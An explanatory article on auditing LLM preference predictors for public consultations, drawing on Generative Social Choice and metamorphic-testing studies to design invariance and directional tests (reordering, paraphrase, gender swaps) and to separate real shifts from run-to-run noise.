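# Testing whether predicted preferences stay stable under reordering, paraphrase and demographic label swaps

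## What do preference predictors do, and why check that their answers stay the same?

A preference predictor is a model that estimates how much a given person would approve of a given statement. Some researchers who design public consultations now use large language models for this. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each participant gives the consultation a submission, which can be free text, ratings of other statements, or both. The model takes this submission and a statement the participant has never seen, and returns a number that estimates the participant's approval.

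Suppose 100 people write down their views on abortion policy, and the organisers want to publish a slate, a short list of statements that represents all 100. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan and other places have used for national policymaking, participants submit statements and vote on one another's, and the slate comes from that pool. A language model can write new statements, which is useful because the statement that twenty people would all gladly sign may well be one that none of them wrote. Since nobody has voted on these new statements, the organisers use a preference predictor to estimate how each of the 100 people would rate them.

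In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) built and piloted a consultation of this kind. For a later version of the paper, they surveyed US residents on 8 and 9 August 2024 and used GPT-4o. Their design needs two kinds of request to the model: discriminative queries, to predict one participant's rating of one statement, and generative queries, to write a statement that a group of participants would approve.

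### From a survey to a predicted rating

Each of the 100 participants first answered four open questions: how often they think about abortion and how it makes them feel, whether it should be legal, where their beliefs come from, and which situations leave them unsure. They then summed up their position in exactly three sentences. Next, they rated five example statements that GPT-4o had written beforehand without access to anyone's answers. For each statement, they answered "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6) and explained their choice in writing. The median participant spent 26 minutes on the survey, so the submissions are detailed for an online survey.

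For a discriminative query, Fish and colleagues put the participant's submission into a single prompt. The prompt starts with a fixed instruction to act as a text-completion tool that helps a user fill out an opinion survey by guessing the next answer. The open questions and the participant's replies follow, then the example statements, each with the participant's rating and reasons. The prompt ends with the new statement and a request for exactly one of the seven rating levels. It can include all five rated statements in the consultation itself, but includes only four in the accuracy test, where the fifth serves as the new statement.

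Unlike the free text, the rated examples let the model calibrate to how a person uses the scale. Two people with the same opinion may use it differently, with one choosing "exceptionally" often and the other almost never.

The prediction is finer than a whole number. Before a language model produces its next token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit), it assigns a probability to each candidate. Since the answer here comes down to one digit, those probabilities amount to a distribution over the seven ratings, and Fish and colleagues take its mean:

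$$\hat{u} = \sum_{k=0}^{6} k \, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$. If the model puts 0.2 on a rating of 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, the likeliest single answer is 4, but the expected rating is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. Fish and colleagues wanted the decimals because they reduce ties when the procedure has to choose which participants best fit a statement. The decimals are handy for a stability test too. A fall from 4.1 to 3.7 shows up, whereas both numbers round to 4.

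Given a group of people and a number $r$, the generative query should return the statement whose $r$-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. With $r = 20$ and a group of 100, this is the statement that maximizes the rating given by the twentieth most enthusiastic person. GPT-4o could not do this in one step and was particularly poor at identifying which people could agree with each other. Fish and colleagues therefore formed clusters of like-minded participants by other means, had the model write a candidate statement for each cluster, scored the candidates with the discriminative query and kept the best. They then removed the twenty people with the highest predicted ratings for that statement and repeated the procedure with the remaining eighty, and so on until the slate had five statements.

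The preference predictor selects the statements and determines which twenty people the procedure treats as represented by each, so a prediction error can affect the final slate through either step.

### How accurate were the predictions?

Fish and colleagues measured accuracy by hiding one of a participant's five example ratings and asking the model to predict it from the rest of the submission. They repeated this for every participant and every example, which gave 500 predictions to compare with real ratings. On a scale from 0 to 6, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points (the mean absolute error).

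This procedure uses only the order of the predicted ratings, so a second measure matters more for it. Fish and colleagues took pairs of predictions whose true ratings differ and counted how often the model put the two in the right order, with a tie counting as half. The model scored 86.7%. A predictor that always returns the same number would score 50%. Most of the mistakes came from pairs whose true ratings differ by one step.

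Fish and colleagues tested whether the model had learned more than which statements are popular and which participants rate generously. It correctly ordered 83.3% of pairs that share a statement, where popularity is no help, and 87.4% of pairs that share a participant, where generosity is no help. The model was therefore picking up something about how particular people relate to particular statements.

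These results are for GPT-4o in August 2024, on one topic in one country, with unusually detailed submissions. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports roughly similar accuracy in a more recent comparison of a language model's predicted support for two recommendations with the votes participants had cast before using the study's interface. The model correctly predicted support or opposition 81% of the time for both recommendations. The correlation between predicted and actual support was 0.79 for one and 0.61 for the other, with mean absolute errors of 17 and 20 points on a scale where 50 separates support from opposition. As a share of the scale, these errors are slightly larger than an error of 0.93 out of 6, but the tasks differ too much to rank the results.

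### The ratings that nobody collected

All of these figures are based on statements that participants had rated, but the consultation relies on predictions for statements they had not rated. As Fish and colleagues acknowledge, the 100 participants never saw the statements that the model wrote from their answers, so nobody knows how they would have rated them. Even the finding by Fish and colleagues that participants prefer a generated statement to one by a random peer 74.5% of the time is based on predicted preferences.

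The model's accuracy on the example statements may not carry over to the new ones. The five examples each express a distinct position, from abortion as a private decision to abortion as the taking of a human life. But three of the five statements on the slate the procedure produced express nearly the same pro-choice view in slightly different words. A participant would presumably rate those three about equally, and the model makes most of its ordering mistakes when ratings are close. The 86.7% therefore probably overstates the model's accuracy on the comparisons the procedure has to make among its own candidates.

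Fish and colleagues collected real ratings of the finished slate from a new sample of 100 people. They matched each person to one statement, with twenty people per statement, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence for the slate but little evidence about the predictions, because the new participants were different people and were matched using their actual ratings.

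In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) faced a more severe version of the problem. They used drug reviews from the web and comments from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and could not feasibly go back to the writers for ratings. Instead, they used a second predictor as the judge and treated its scores as the true ones. It also ran on GPT-4o, but its prompt made the model write out its reasoning before giving a score.

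Boehmer and colleagues checked both predictors against real votes, using the 51 Bowling Green users who had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on other people's comments. Each predictor gave the upvoted comments a higher average score than the downvoted ones for 84% of these users. Although the predictors had the same success rate and were built on the same model, the margins by which they scored each user's upvoted comments above the downvoted ones had a correlation of only 0.13 across users.

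Boehmer and colleagues welcome that low figure, since a judge ought not to share the quirks of the system under evaluation. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on an individual prediction, because two prompts to one model can perform equally well in aggregate and still differ a great deal on how strongly a given person prefers one set of statements to another. This does not demonstrate instability, though, because the two prompts ask for somewhat different things (one has the model deduct points when a statement leaves out details that the person mentioned), and margins based on ten votes per person are noisy. Boehmer and colleagues do warn, separately, that individual GPT-4o responses can be "very prompt-dependent".

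### Testing without a right answer

Software engineers have long faced the same difficulty. A test oracle is a mechanism that determines whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed testing such programs by running them again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs have the expected relationship.

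One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a reported length of 34 is the minimum. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from A to B must be as long as the shortest path from B to A. So the tester swaps the start and the destination. If the program now returns 31, the tester knows it has made a mistake, even without knowing the true distance. Another of their examples, closer to consultations, is that swapping two equations in a system of linear equations must not change the solution.

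A rule like this, which describes how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way, is called a metamorphic relation. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. They stress that a relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a program that breaks it has a fault, but one that satisfies it may still be wrong. For example, a route finder could return a distance of 34 in both directions when the true distance is 30.

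The method has already had large trials on language models, though on language tasks rather than people's preferences. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models and found that the outputs broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average. In one case, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it answered "neutral" for the original text but "entailment" (the sentence does follow) for a paraphrase. The two answers cannot both be right, so the test exposes a fault before anyone has decided which is wrong. However, when Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, a large share were false alarms, mostly because of limits inherent in applying the method to natural language, where rephrasing a sentence safely is harder than rearranging an equation.

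To test whether a preference predictor is stable, a tester records its predicted rating for one participant and one newly written statement. The tester then reorders the participant's rated examples, or rewords an answer without changing its meaning, and runs the prediction again. Neither the participant nor the statement has changed, so a substantial difference needs an explanation. Some difference may appear even when the input is identical, because language models do not always return the same output. The tester can also replace a stated demographic attribute, such as the participant's gender, but this test is more contentious because people can disagree about whether the prediction should stay the same.

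This stability check is attractive for consultations because it needs no ratings from anyone. An organiser can run it on the live submissions and on statements that have no real ratings.

### Accurate is one thing, stable another

A stability test cannot say what the participant really thinks, but it can put a floor under the error. Let $u$ be the rating that the participant would give, and let $a$ and $b$ be the predictions from two orderings of the same submission. Whatever $u$ is,

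$$|a - u| + |b - u| \ge |a - b|.$$

If a model predicts 4.1 under one ordering and 2.6 under the other, its two errors total at least 1.5, so at least one prediction is off by 0.75 or more. This assumes only that both predictions are of the same $u$, meaning that the reordering gave the model no new information about the person.

A predictor's published accuracy does not show how much its predictions change when its examples are reordered. If a predictor has a mean absolute error of 0.93 under each of two orderings, the average gap between its two predictions can be anything from zero to 1.86, nearly two steps on a seven-step scale. For example, a participant whose true rating is 3 might get a prediction of 3.9 under one ordering and 2.1 under the other. Each prediction is reasonably close to the true rating, but the first would put this person among a statement's plausible supporters and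 the second probably would not.

Fish and colleagues' results don't suggest that GPT-4o swung by that much, but their accuracy test was not designed to measure this. They did find that the generative query lacked robustness, so they produced several candidates and kept the best. The discriminative query calls the model only once for each participant and statement.

Stability alone doesn't make a predictor useful. A program that returns 3 for every participant and every statement will pass any test that checks for an unchanged answer, because reordering or rewording the submission, or swapping the stated gender, has no effect on its output. But the program is useless, as its pairwise score of 50% shows.

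A program that ignores submissions and returns each statement's average rating in the population fails less obviously. It is exactly as stable as the constant predictor. On a topic where some statements are much more popular than others, its average error might look tolerable, but it would predict the same high rating for a pro-choice statement from committed opponents of abortion as from everyone else. When participants are compared on the same statement, the program produces only ties and scores 50%, while GPT-4o scored 83.3%. An auditor who reports that a predictor is stable should also report its score on these within-statement comparisons, measured on real participants' ratings.

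## Which changes to the input should leave predicted approval unchanged?

A stability test needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which differences count as failures. Let $f$ be the preference predictor and $x = (s, \alpha)$ its input, where $s$ is a participant's submission and $\alpha$ is a statement. A transformation $T$ changes the submission in a known way and leaves the statement alone. For a tolerance $t$, the predictor violates the relation when

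$$|f(T(x)) - f(x)| > t$$

With a tolerance of $t = 0.5$ on the 0 to 6 scale, a prediction that moves from 4.1 to 3.7 passes and one that moves from 4.1 to 2.6 fails. The tolerance has to allow for run-to-run variation. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) points out that simulated survey personas answer equivalent prompts in systematically different ways, so the tolerance may need to be larger still.

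The inequality is only half of the definition. Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x, x') \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x), f(x'))$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a relation between the two inputs, such as "$x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$", and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation that the outputs should then have. If the second text is not a paraphrase, a difference between the outputs is not evidence of a fault. Every test in an audit therefore needs a stated condition under which it is valid. Cho and colleagues also give the model the same instructions in both runs. For a preference predictor, the model version and the rating scale should stay the same too, because otherwise it is unclear which change affected the prediction.

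*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on testing language software, introduced two types of test that fit this scheme. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that should not matter and expects the same prediction. In a directional expectation test, the change should matter, and the tester expects the prediction to move in a particular direction.

### Reordering, rewording and relabelling

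Suppose a submission consists of free text $w$ and rated examples $e_1, \dots, e_m$. Write $a \approx_t b$ when $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $t$. For any rearrangement $\pi$ of the examples, the reordering relation is

$$f(w, e_{\pi(1)}, \dots, e_{\pi(m)}, \alpha) \approx_t f(w, e_1, \dots, e_m, \alpha)$$

Reordering a person's ratings should leave predicted approval unchanged if the order carries no information about the person. That is plausible for the ratings that Fish and colleagues collected, because they asked the rating questions in random order. Each rating must stay with its statement and explanation. The test is not valid if an explanation depends on the order, as "better than the previous one" does.

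Reordering free text is riskier because it can change the meaning. "I used to oppose abortion. Then my sister needed one" describes a change of mind, and reversing the sentences obscures that change. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of 191 relations includes shuffling sentences, which should leave the output equivalent, and changing the order of actions, which should change it. An auditor should reorder only the parts that can be read in any order without changing the meaning.

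For rewording, the relation is $f(w', e, \alpha) \approx_t f(w, e, \alpha)$, where $e$ stands for all the rated examples. It is valid if $w'$ expresses the same position as $w$, with the same strength, certainty, exceptions and reasons, which is hard to achieve.

A label swap replaces a stated attribute $a$ with another, $b$, and the invariance relation is $f(s_{a \to b}, \alpha) \approx_t f(s, \alpha)$. To isolate the label's effect, the rest of the submission must not reveal the attribute. If a participant writes "when I was pregnant" and the auditor changes "woman" to "man", the prediction may change because the combination is odd. The auditor also has to find every copy of the label. Zheng and colleagues describe studies that use demographic changes to uncover fairness violations, but whether a given shift is a fault depends on which changes count as justified.

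### When the output is a list

Fish and colleagues send one participant per discriminative query, so the order of the participants cannot affect anyone's predicted rating. An organiser who wants to save money might instead put many submissions into one prompt and ask for a list of ratings. Reordering the participants should then reorder the list. Mathematicians call this equivariance:

$$F(\pi X) = \pi F(X)$$

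where $X$ is the list of submissions, $F$ returns the list of predictions and $\pi$ rearranges both in the same way. In practice the two sides should agree within the tolerance.

When participants are reordered, the auditor should match predictions by participant, using an identifier that says nothing about the person. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have predicted ratings of 5, 2 and 4. If the auditor submits them in the order Chloe, Ana, Ben, the list should read 4, 5, 2. Comparing the two lists position by position would show three changes, although nobody's prediction has changed. A predictor that returned 5, 2, 4 both times would pass that comparison, even though it had given Ana's rating to Chloe, Ben's to Ana and Chloe's to Ben.

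The same applies to a prompt that contains several statements. Each statement should keep its predicted rating wherever it stands in the list.

Reordering participants should not change which views the slate represents, because the slate belongs to the whole group. But it can, even when every prediction stays the same. If two people tie for twentieth place among a statement's supporters and the software picks whoever comes first in the file, swapping their order removes a different person and alters the remaining rounds. This is a fault in the selection procedure, but an auditor who looks only at the final slate might blame the predictor.

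### Where to make the change and where to look for its effect

Fish and colleagues give the discriminative query each participant's own words, but a model summarises the participant's free text before the generative step. The summary has three lists (the aspects the person finds most important, specific details and examples, and background) and a short overall account. One reason they give for keeping this step is that it might reduce bias from people's writing styles. This implies that a summary should stay the same when only the writing style changes, which an auditor can test by paraphrasing the raw answers and comparing the resulting summaries.

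Changing the final prompt tests only the last step, while changing the raw submission tests the whole chain but also includes the summariser's run-to-run variation in the result. Running both tests lets the auditor find the source of any instability. If predictions stay the same when the summary is fixed but change when the model regenerates it, the summary is the likely source.

Changing one participant's input can also affect other participants. To find like-minded groups, Fish and colleagues draw 50 bullet points at random from all the summaries and have the model rate how well each participant aligns with each point. Rewording one person's answer can therefore change the points everyone is rated on. An auditor who paraphrases a single submission should also check how other participants are grouped.

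There are four levels at which to look for an effect, and a predictor can pass at one and fail at another:

- **One rating.** The basic inequality applies to one participant and one statement.
- **The ranking of statements.** A participant's predicted ratings should put the statements in the same order before and after the change. Kendall's tau measures this: the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. With five statements there are ten pairs, so one swap of neighbours gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.
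- **The gap between groups.** Let $G$ be the average prediction for one group minus the average for another. If a paraphrase raises every rating in the first group by 0.3 and none in the second, each rating passes at $t = 0.5$, yet the gap has moved by 0.3.
- **The slate.** The auditor runs the selection again and compares the statements chosen and the people matched to each.

A change to the input can alter predicted ratings without changing their ranking. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Most models became less accurate, but their ranking barely changed, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. The study ranked models by accuracy and did not involve preferences, but a participant's ranking would also stay the same if a rewording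 lowered all of their predicted ratings by the same amount.

Whether such a uniform shift matters depends on the selection procedure. Fish and colleagues' procedure uses only the order of the predicted ratings, so adding 0.3 to all of them does not change the slate. Boehmer and colleagues count how many participants' ratings reach a set threshold. If the threshold is 5, a shift from 4.8 to 5.1 makes a participant count as an approver, so adding the same 0.3 could change which statement wins. The auditor has to know the procedure before deciding which level to test most strictly.

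### Comparing statements that are never worded the same way twice

Fish and colleagues run their generative prompt at a setting that makes the output random, so two runs on identical submissions normally give different texts. Comparing the wording would show a change every time, but the organisers care about whether the statements win similar approval from the same people.

The auditor can generate $K$ statements from the original submissions and another $K$ from the transformed ones, then score all of them with the same discriminative query. The query should use the original submissions for both batches. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the generator or the predictor, and the auditor could not tell which. Each statement's score can be the quantity the procedure is designed to maximise, such as its twentieth-highest predicted rating or the number of people who approve at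 a given level.

One generated statement per version of the input is too few. Fish and colleagues generated statements for random groups of four participants and compared them with the statements the four had written themselves, scoring each statement by its lowest predicted rating in the group. A single generated statement beat all four participants' statements 61.1% of the time, while the best of four generated statements did so 79.0% of the time. Because generated statements vary this much by chance, the auditor also needs two batches from the unchanged input to measure how much batches differ when the input stays the same.

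Two statements might each have twenty approvers and share none of them, so the auditor should compare more than totals, also counting how many participants approve of the typical statement from one batch but not the one from the other. Statement length should be checked too, because Boehmer and colleagues observed that language models rate short, generic statements more favourably. If the transformed input produces blander statements, predicted approval may rise without any gain in representation. The auditor can also score both batches with a separate evaluator, as Boehmer and colleagues did.

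### Tests that an unresponsive model fails

A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, and Lunardi and colleagues found something close to this. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that answered most consistently across paraphrases tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while the correlation among larger models was +0.79. Six of the 34 models averaged 24% on questions with four options and had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as one would expect if they picked the same option regardless of the question.

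Cho and colleagues found that in about 27% of their tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong.

Directional relations catch the unresponsive model. If a change should lower approval, the relation is

$$f(T(x)) \le f(x) - m$$

where the margin $m$ is large enough to exceed run-to-run variation. A constant predictor fails for any positive $m$.

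The most drastic change is to reverse the stance. If a submission that argued for legal abortion is rewritten to argue against it, predicted approval of a pro-choice statement should fall sharply. The auditor also needs to swap the person's ratings of opposing examples and rewrite the explanations, or leave the ratings out of both runs. Otherwise the input combines free text that opposes abortion with a rating of "exceptionally" for a pro-choice example, and no particular prediction is right.

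When a person's text is changed to express stronger support, predicted approval should rise, or at least not fall, only for statements at least as strong as the new text. Suppose someone moves from "abortion should mostly be legal" to "abortion should be legal without any limits". Their approval should rise or stay the same for a statement that demands legality without limits, but it may well fall for one that proposes legality in the first three months only, because that compromise no longer captures their view. There must also be room on the scale for an increase, since a prediction of 5.9 can hardly go up.

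Deleting a decisive reason tests whether the prediction depends on what the participant considers important. Suppose someone supports legal abortion only because a ban would endanger women's health, and the statement rests on that argument. Deleting that reason should lower predicted approval. The auditor has to delete it everywhere it appears in the submission. If the rest of the submission supports the statement on other grounds, the direction of the change is unclear, and the auditor can require only that the prediction move by more than $t$.

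An auditor can find out which words a predictor relies on through occlusion, which means removing words one at a time and recording how much the output changes. Occlusion was the most effective of the methods for finding influential words that Chen and Besenk (2026) compared in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. They studied small text classifiers, but occlusion requires only the model's outputs, so it also works on a preference predictor. If removing the reason a participant calls decisive barely changes the prediction, while removing a place name changes it a lot, the predictor should be examined further.

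Failures on directional tests are common enough to justify running them. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges how positive a text is, adding emphatic adverbs should make the score stronger. The three models that Cho and colleagues tested failed this test 14% of the time. Adding a negation should change the answer, but it didn't in 27% of tests across four language tasks. Both figures include false alarms.

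### Building a paraphrase that keeps the opinion

Cho and colleagues checked violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was errors in changing the input. They give the example of replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review, which may legitimately raise the score.

Small changes in meaning matter more for predicted approval than for most language tasks. Zheng and colleagues illustrate an invariance relation by changing "good" to "excellent", which is reasonable if the only possible outputs are positive, neutral and negative. But on a seven-level scale, "a good policy" and "an excellent policy" can deserve different ratings.

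A faithful paraphrase of "I think abortion should probably stay legal in most cases, though late ones make me uneasy" is "In most cases abortion should probably remain legal, I think, although I feel uneasy about late ones." The version "Abortion should remain legal, although late ones make me uneasy" keeps the stance but drops "probably" and "in most cases". Ending the sentence with "although late ones are wrong" replaces unease with a moral judgment. An auditor who used either version could mistake a sensible change in predicted approval for instability.

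The amount of detail can matter as well, depending on how the predictor works. The one by Boehmer and colleagues combines two scores from 1 to 6, for how far the person would agree with the statement and for how many of the person's specific details it contains:

$$\text{predicted approval} = \text{agreement} - \frac{6 - \text{specificity}}{5}$$

Suppose a paraphrase adds an illustration that the statement lacks, which lowers specificity from 5 to 3 while agreement stays at 5. The prediction then drops from 4.8 to 4.4 by design, so a paraphrase meant to leave it unchanged should neither add nor drop details.

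Language models can write candidate paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for five versions of each question that kept the meaning and avoided negations. Avoiding negations is sensible for opinions too, since "should be legal" and "should not be banned" differ in emphasis. The model that writes the paraphrases should not be the one under test. Cho and colleagues used one of the three models they tested to rewrite inputs, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

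Lunardi and colleagues checked their paraphrases indirectly. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth version, which is some evidence that the later versions had not drifted in meaning. They were also reassured that the models gave more distinct answers with more paraphrases. This is weak evidence of faithful wording, because adding a version, faithful or not, cannot reduce the number of distinct answers.

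Chen and Besenk used a more direct filter. A second model estimates the probability that the original entails the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite entails the original, and the filter uses the lower of the two:

$$M(x, x') = \min\big(P(x \text{ entails } x'),\; P(x' \text{ entails } x)\big)$$

Entailment must hold in both directions. "Abortion should be legal and free" entails "abortion should be legal", so a one-way check would allow a rewrite that drops the demand for free access. A further filter removes clumsily worded texts. In one experiment on film reviews, deleting an influential word changed the prediction in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after the filters removed invalid texts.

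Human annotators agreed that 94.7% of the rewrites that passed the entailment check kept the original label. But the label was a broad category, such as positive or negative, and the pass mark was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, changing "superb" to "good" scores 0.74, so even a much stricter pass mark would let it through. Automatic filters are useful for removing bad paraphrases, but passing one doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase expresses an opinion as strongly as the original.

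People have to check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Two reviewers who do not know the predictions can compare each pair of texts and answer separate questions about the stance, its strength, the hedges, the exceptions and the reasons. If they are asked only whether the texts "mean the same", they can easily overlook a missing "probably".

Participants are the best judges of whether a reworded answer still says what they meant. At the end of the survey, the organisers can show each person a reworded answer and ask whether they would be happy to submit it in place of the original. They should occasionally include a version with a deliberately altered hedge, to check whether tired participants approve everything. Neither Chen and Besenk nor Lunardi and colleagues went back to the people who had written their film reviews and exam questions, but organisers of a live consultation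 can reach participants at least until the survey closes. They should collect all approvals before the auditor runs the predictor, so that nobody can discard a paraphrase because of its result.

### A sample battery for one consultation

The tests below are sized for a consultation with 100 participants and a slate of five statements. Testing one version of every submission takes 500 discriminative queries, so the 17 versions in the first seven rows take at most 8,500. The last two rows need 40 generated statements, including two batches of ten from the unchanged submissions, and 4,000 queries to score them. These version counts are starting points, and a small pilot would show whether they are enough.

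| Change | Where to make it | Expected result | Valid only if | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the identical input again | Final prompt | Same rating, apart from run-to-run variation | Model version and settings stay fixed | 5 |
| Shuffle the rated examples | Final prompt | Same rating and same ranking of statements | Explanations move with their ratings and do not refer to one another | 5 |
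| Paraphrase the free text | Raw submission | Same rating, ranking and gap between groups | Reviewers, and if possible the participant, approve the wording | 3 |
| Swap the stated gender | Everywhere it appears | Record the shift; decide beforehand whether it should be zero | The rest of the submission does not reveal gender | 1 |
| Reverse the stance | Free text, ratings and explanations | Lower rating for a statement the person favoured | The new submission is consistent | 1 |
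| Strengthen the support | Free text | Rating rises or stays level | The statement is at least as strong as the new text | 1 |
| Delete a decisive reason | Everywhere it appears | Lower rating for a statement that rests on it | No other part of the submission supports the statement equally well | 1 |
| Reorder the participants | Generative prompt | New statements win similar approval from the same people | The scoring query reads the original submissions | 10 statements |
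| Paraphrase all submissions | Before the summaries | New statements win similar approval from the same people | The paraphrases have passed review, and the scoring query reads the originals | 10 statements |

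## How can an auditor tell a real shift from random variation?

Suppose an auditor shuffles a participant's rated examples and the predicted rating falls from 4.1 to 3.7. The new order may have caused the drop, but resubmitting the examples in their original order might have produced one just as large. The auditor cannot interpret any other stability test without first measuring run-to-run variation, which is how much the outputs differ when the same input is submitted repeatedly.

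Much of this variation arises because the software normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token. Yet *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that even at temperature 0, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct under exact repeats, and 57% when the inputs were slightly changed. A tester who saw only the second figure would attribute all of the variation to the input changes. Outputs from hosted models are especially hard to reproduce because, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, the provider controls the hardware and how requests are grouped.

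Fish and colleagues use the expected rating, which removes a lot of noise by avoiding the random draw. In the earlier example with an expected rating of 4.1, a drawn rating would have a variance of 0.49, while the expected rating changes only if the probabilities change. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) ran each of its set-ups 50 times and found that token probabilities vary between identical runs.

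Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured run-to-run variation in a related task. They built 1,000 personas from the recorded attributes of real respondents to the European Social Survey and had GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, in three separate calls. Two answers to the same question from the same persona differed 29.5% of the time. On average, 17.5% of the variance in answers came from repeating the call. The other 82.5% came from stable differences between personas; this share is the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of test–retest reliability. The model worked from lists of attributes and gave single answers at temperature 1, so the figures could be quite different for a predictor that reads people's own words and averages over probabilities.

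### Subtracting the noise

An auditor needs repeated runs of the unchanged input as a baseline. Tests commonly compare one output from before a change to the input with one from after it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each output is a single draw from a distribution, so the two can differ even if the change had no effect.

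Suppose the auditor takes one participant and one statement, submits the identical input many times, and finds that the predictions have a variance of 0.04. The auditor then submits many different orderings of the examples, once each, and the variance is 0.13. This larger figure includes the effect of ordering and the run-to-run variation. If the two are independent and the run-to-run part is about the same for every ordering, the variances add:

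$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{order}} = 0.13 - 0.04 = 0.09$$

The standard deviation due to ordering is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3 rating points. If the effects are roughly normal, about two thirds of orderings would put the prediction for this participant within 0.3 points of the average over all orderings.

Given the same numbers and a tolerance of 0.5 on single predictions, two runs of the identical input would differ by more than the tolerance about 8% of the time, and two runs with different orderings about 33% of the time. Reporting the 33% failure rate without the 8% baseline would overstate the effect of ordering.

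Averaging five runs of each ordering would reduce the run-to-run variance from 0.04 to 0.008. It would not reduce the 0.09 due to ordering, because every run of a given ordering has the same order effect.

Variances are hard to estimate from a few runs. If five identical runs have a variance of 0.04, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance is about 0.014 to 0.33. The auditor should therefore pool the estimates over all participants and statements. With 500 participant–statement pairs and five runs of each, the pooled figure is accurate to within about 6%, though some submissions will be noisier than this average. The subtraction can also give a negative number when the order effect is small. Negative estimates are worth reporting unchanged, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards.

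### What each measure of instability misses

For participant $i$, let $d_i = f(T(x_i)) - f(x_i)$ be the shift in predicted rating after a change $T$ to the input. An auditor can summarise these shifts in several ways, each of which misses something.

| Measure | What the auditor calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed shift | The average of $d_i$ | Opposite shifts, which cancel |
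| Mean absolute shift | The average of $\lvert d_i \rvert$ | Direction; it is also above zero when there is only noise |
| Share of approvals that flip | How many predictions cross the approval threshold | Any movement that stays on one side |
| Rank correlation | How far the order of the predictions is preserved | A shift that affects every prediction equally |
| Distance between answer distributions | How far probability moves between ratings | Which people moved, if the auditor pools everyone |

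Suppose a new ordering raises the predicted rating of a pro-choice statement by 0.6 points for 50 supporters of legal abortion and lowers it by 0.6 points for 50 opponents. The mean signed shift is zero, but the mean absolute shift is 0.6 points and the gap between the two groups has grown by 1.2 points.

The mean absolute shift needs its own baseline. With the variances from the ordering example, two identical runs differ by 0.23 points on average, and two runs with different orderings differ by 0.41.

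A flip count depends on how many people's scores are near the threshold. With a threshold of 5, even a move from 1.0 to 4.8 is not a flip. The auditor should count flips in each direction, because ten new approvals and ten lost ones leave the total number of approvals unchanged.

High agreement between runs can also be misleading when nearly everyone gets the same answer. In the experiment by Suchecki and Florès, the question about interest in politics had the highest exact agreement of the fifteen questions (92.1%) but the lowest intraclass correlation (0.645). GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of personas in the main sample, so answers varied little between personas, and noise made up over a third of the variation.

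Correlations have the opposite weakness, because both ordinary and rank correlations miss a uniform shift. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), models answered a workplace survey as the same respondents in Lithuanian and in English. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.889 but differed by 0.26 points per question on average.

The distance between two distributions detects changes that leave the expected rating the same. If a model first puts all its probability on 4, then splits it evenly between 2 and 6, the expected rating is 4 both times. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of rating steps that probability has to move, is 2. This change has no immediate consequence if the consultation uses only expected ratings, but the model has gone from predicting one rating to splitting its prediction between two opposite views.

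Standardised effect sizes can also make a small shift look large. Cohen's d for paired data divides the mean shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. If predictions rise by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, d is 1, which researchers conventionally call large. The mean shift in rating points is easier to judge.

### Showing that a predictor is stable

Suppose the mean signed shift is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval, −0.09 to 0.69, includes zero, so the shift is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a shift of more than two thirds of a rating step. If a nonsignificant shift were enough to call a predictor stable, an auditor could make that verdict more likely by collecting less data.

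Large samples create the reverse problem, because even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen.

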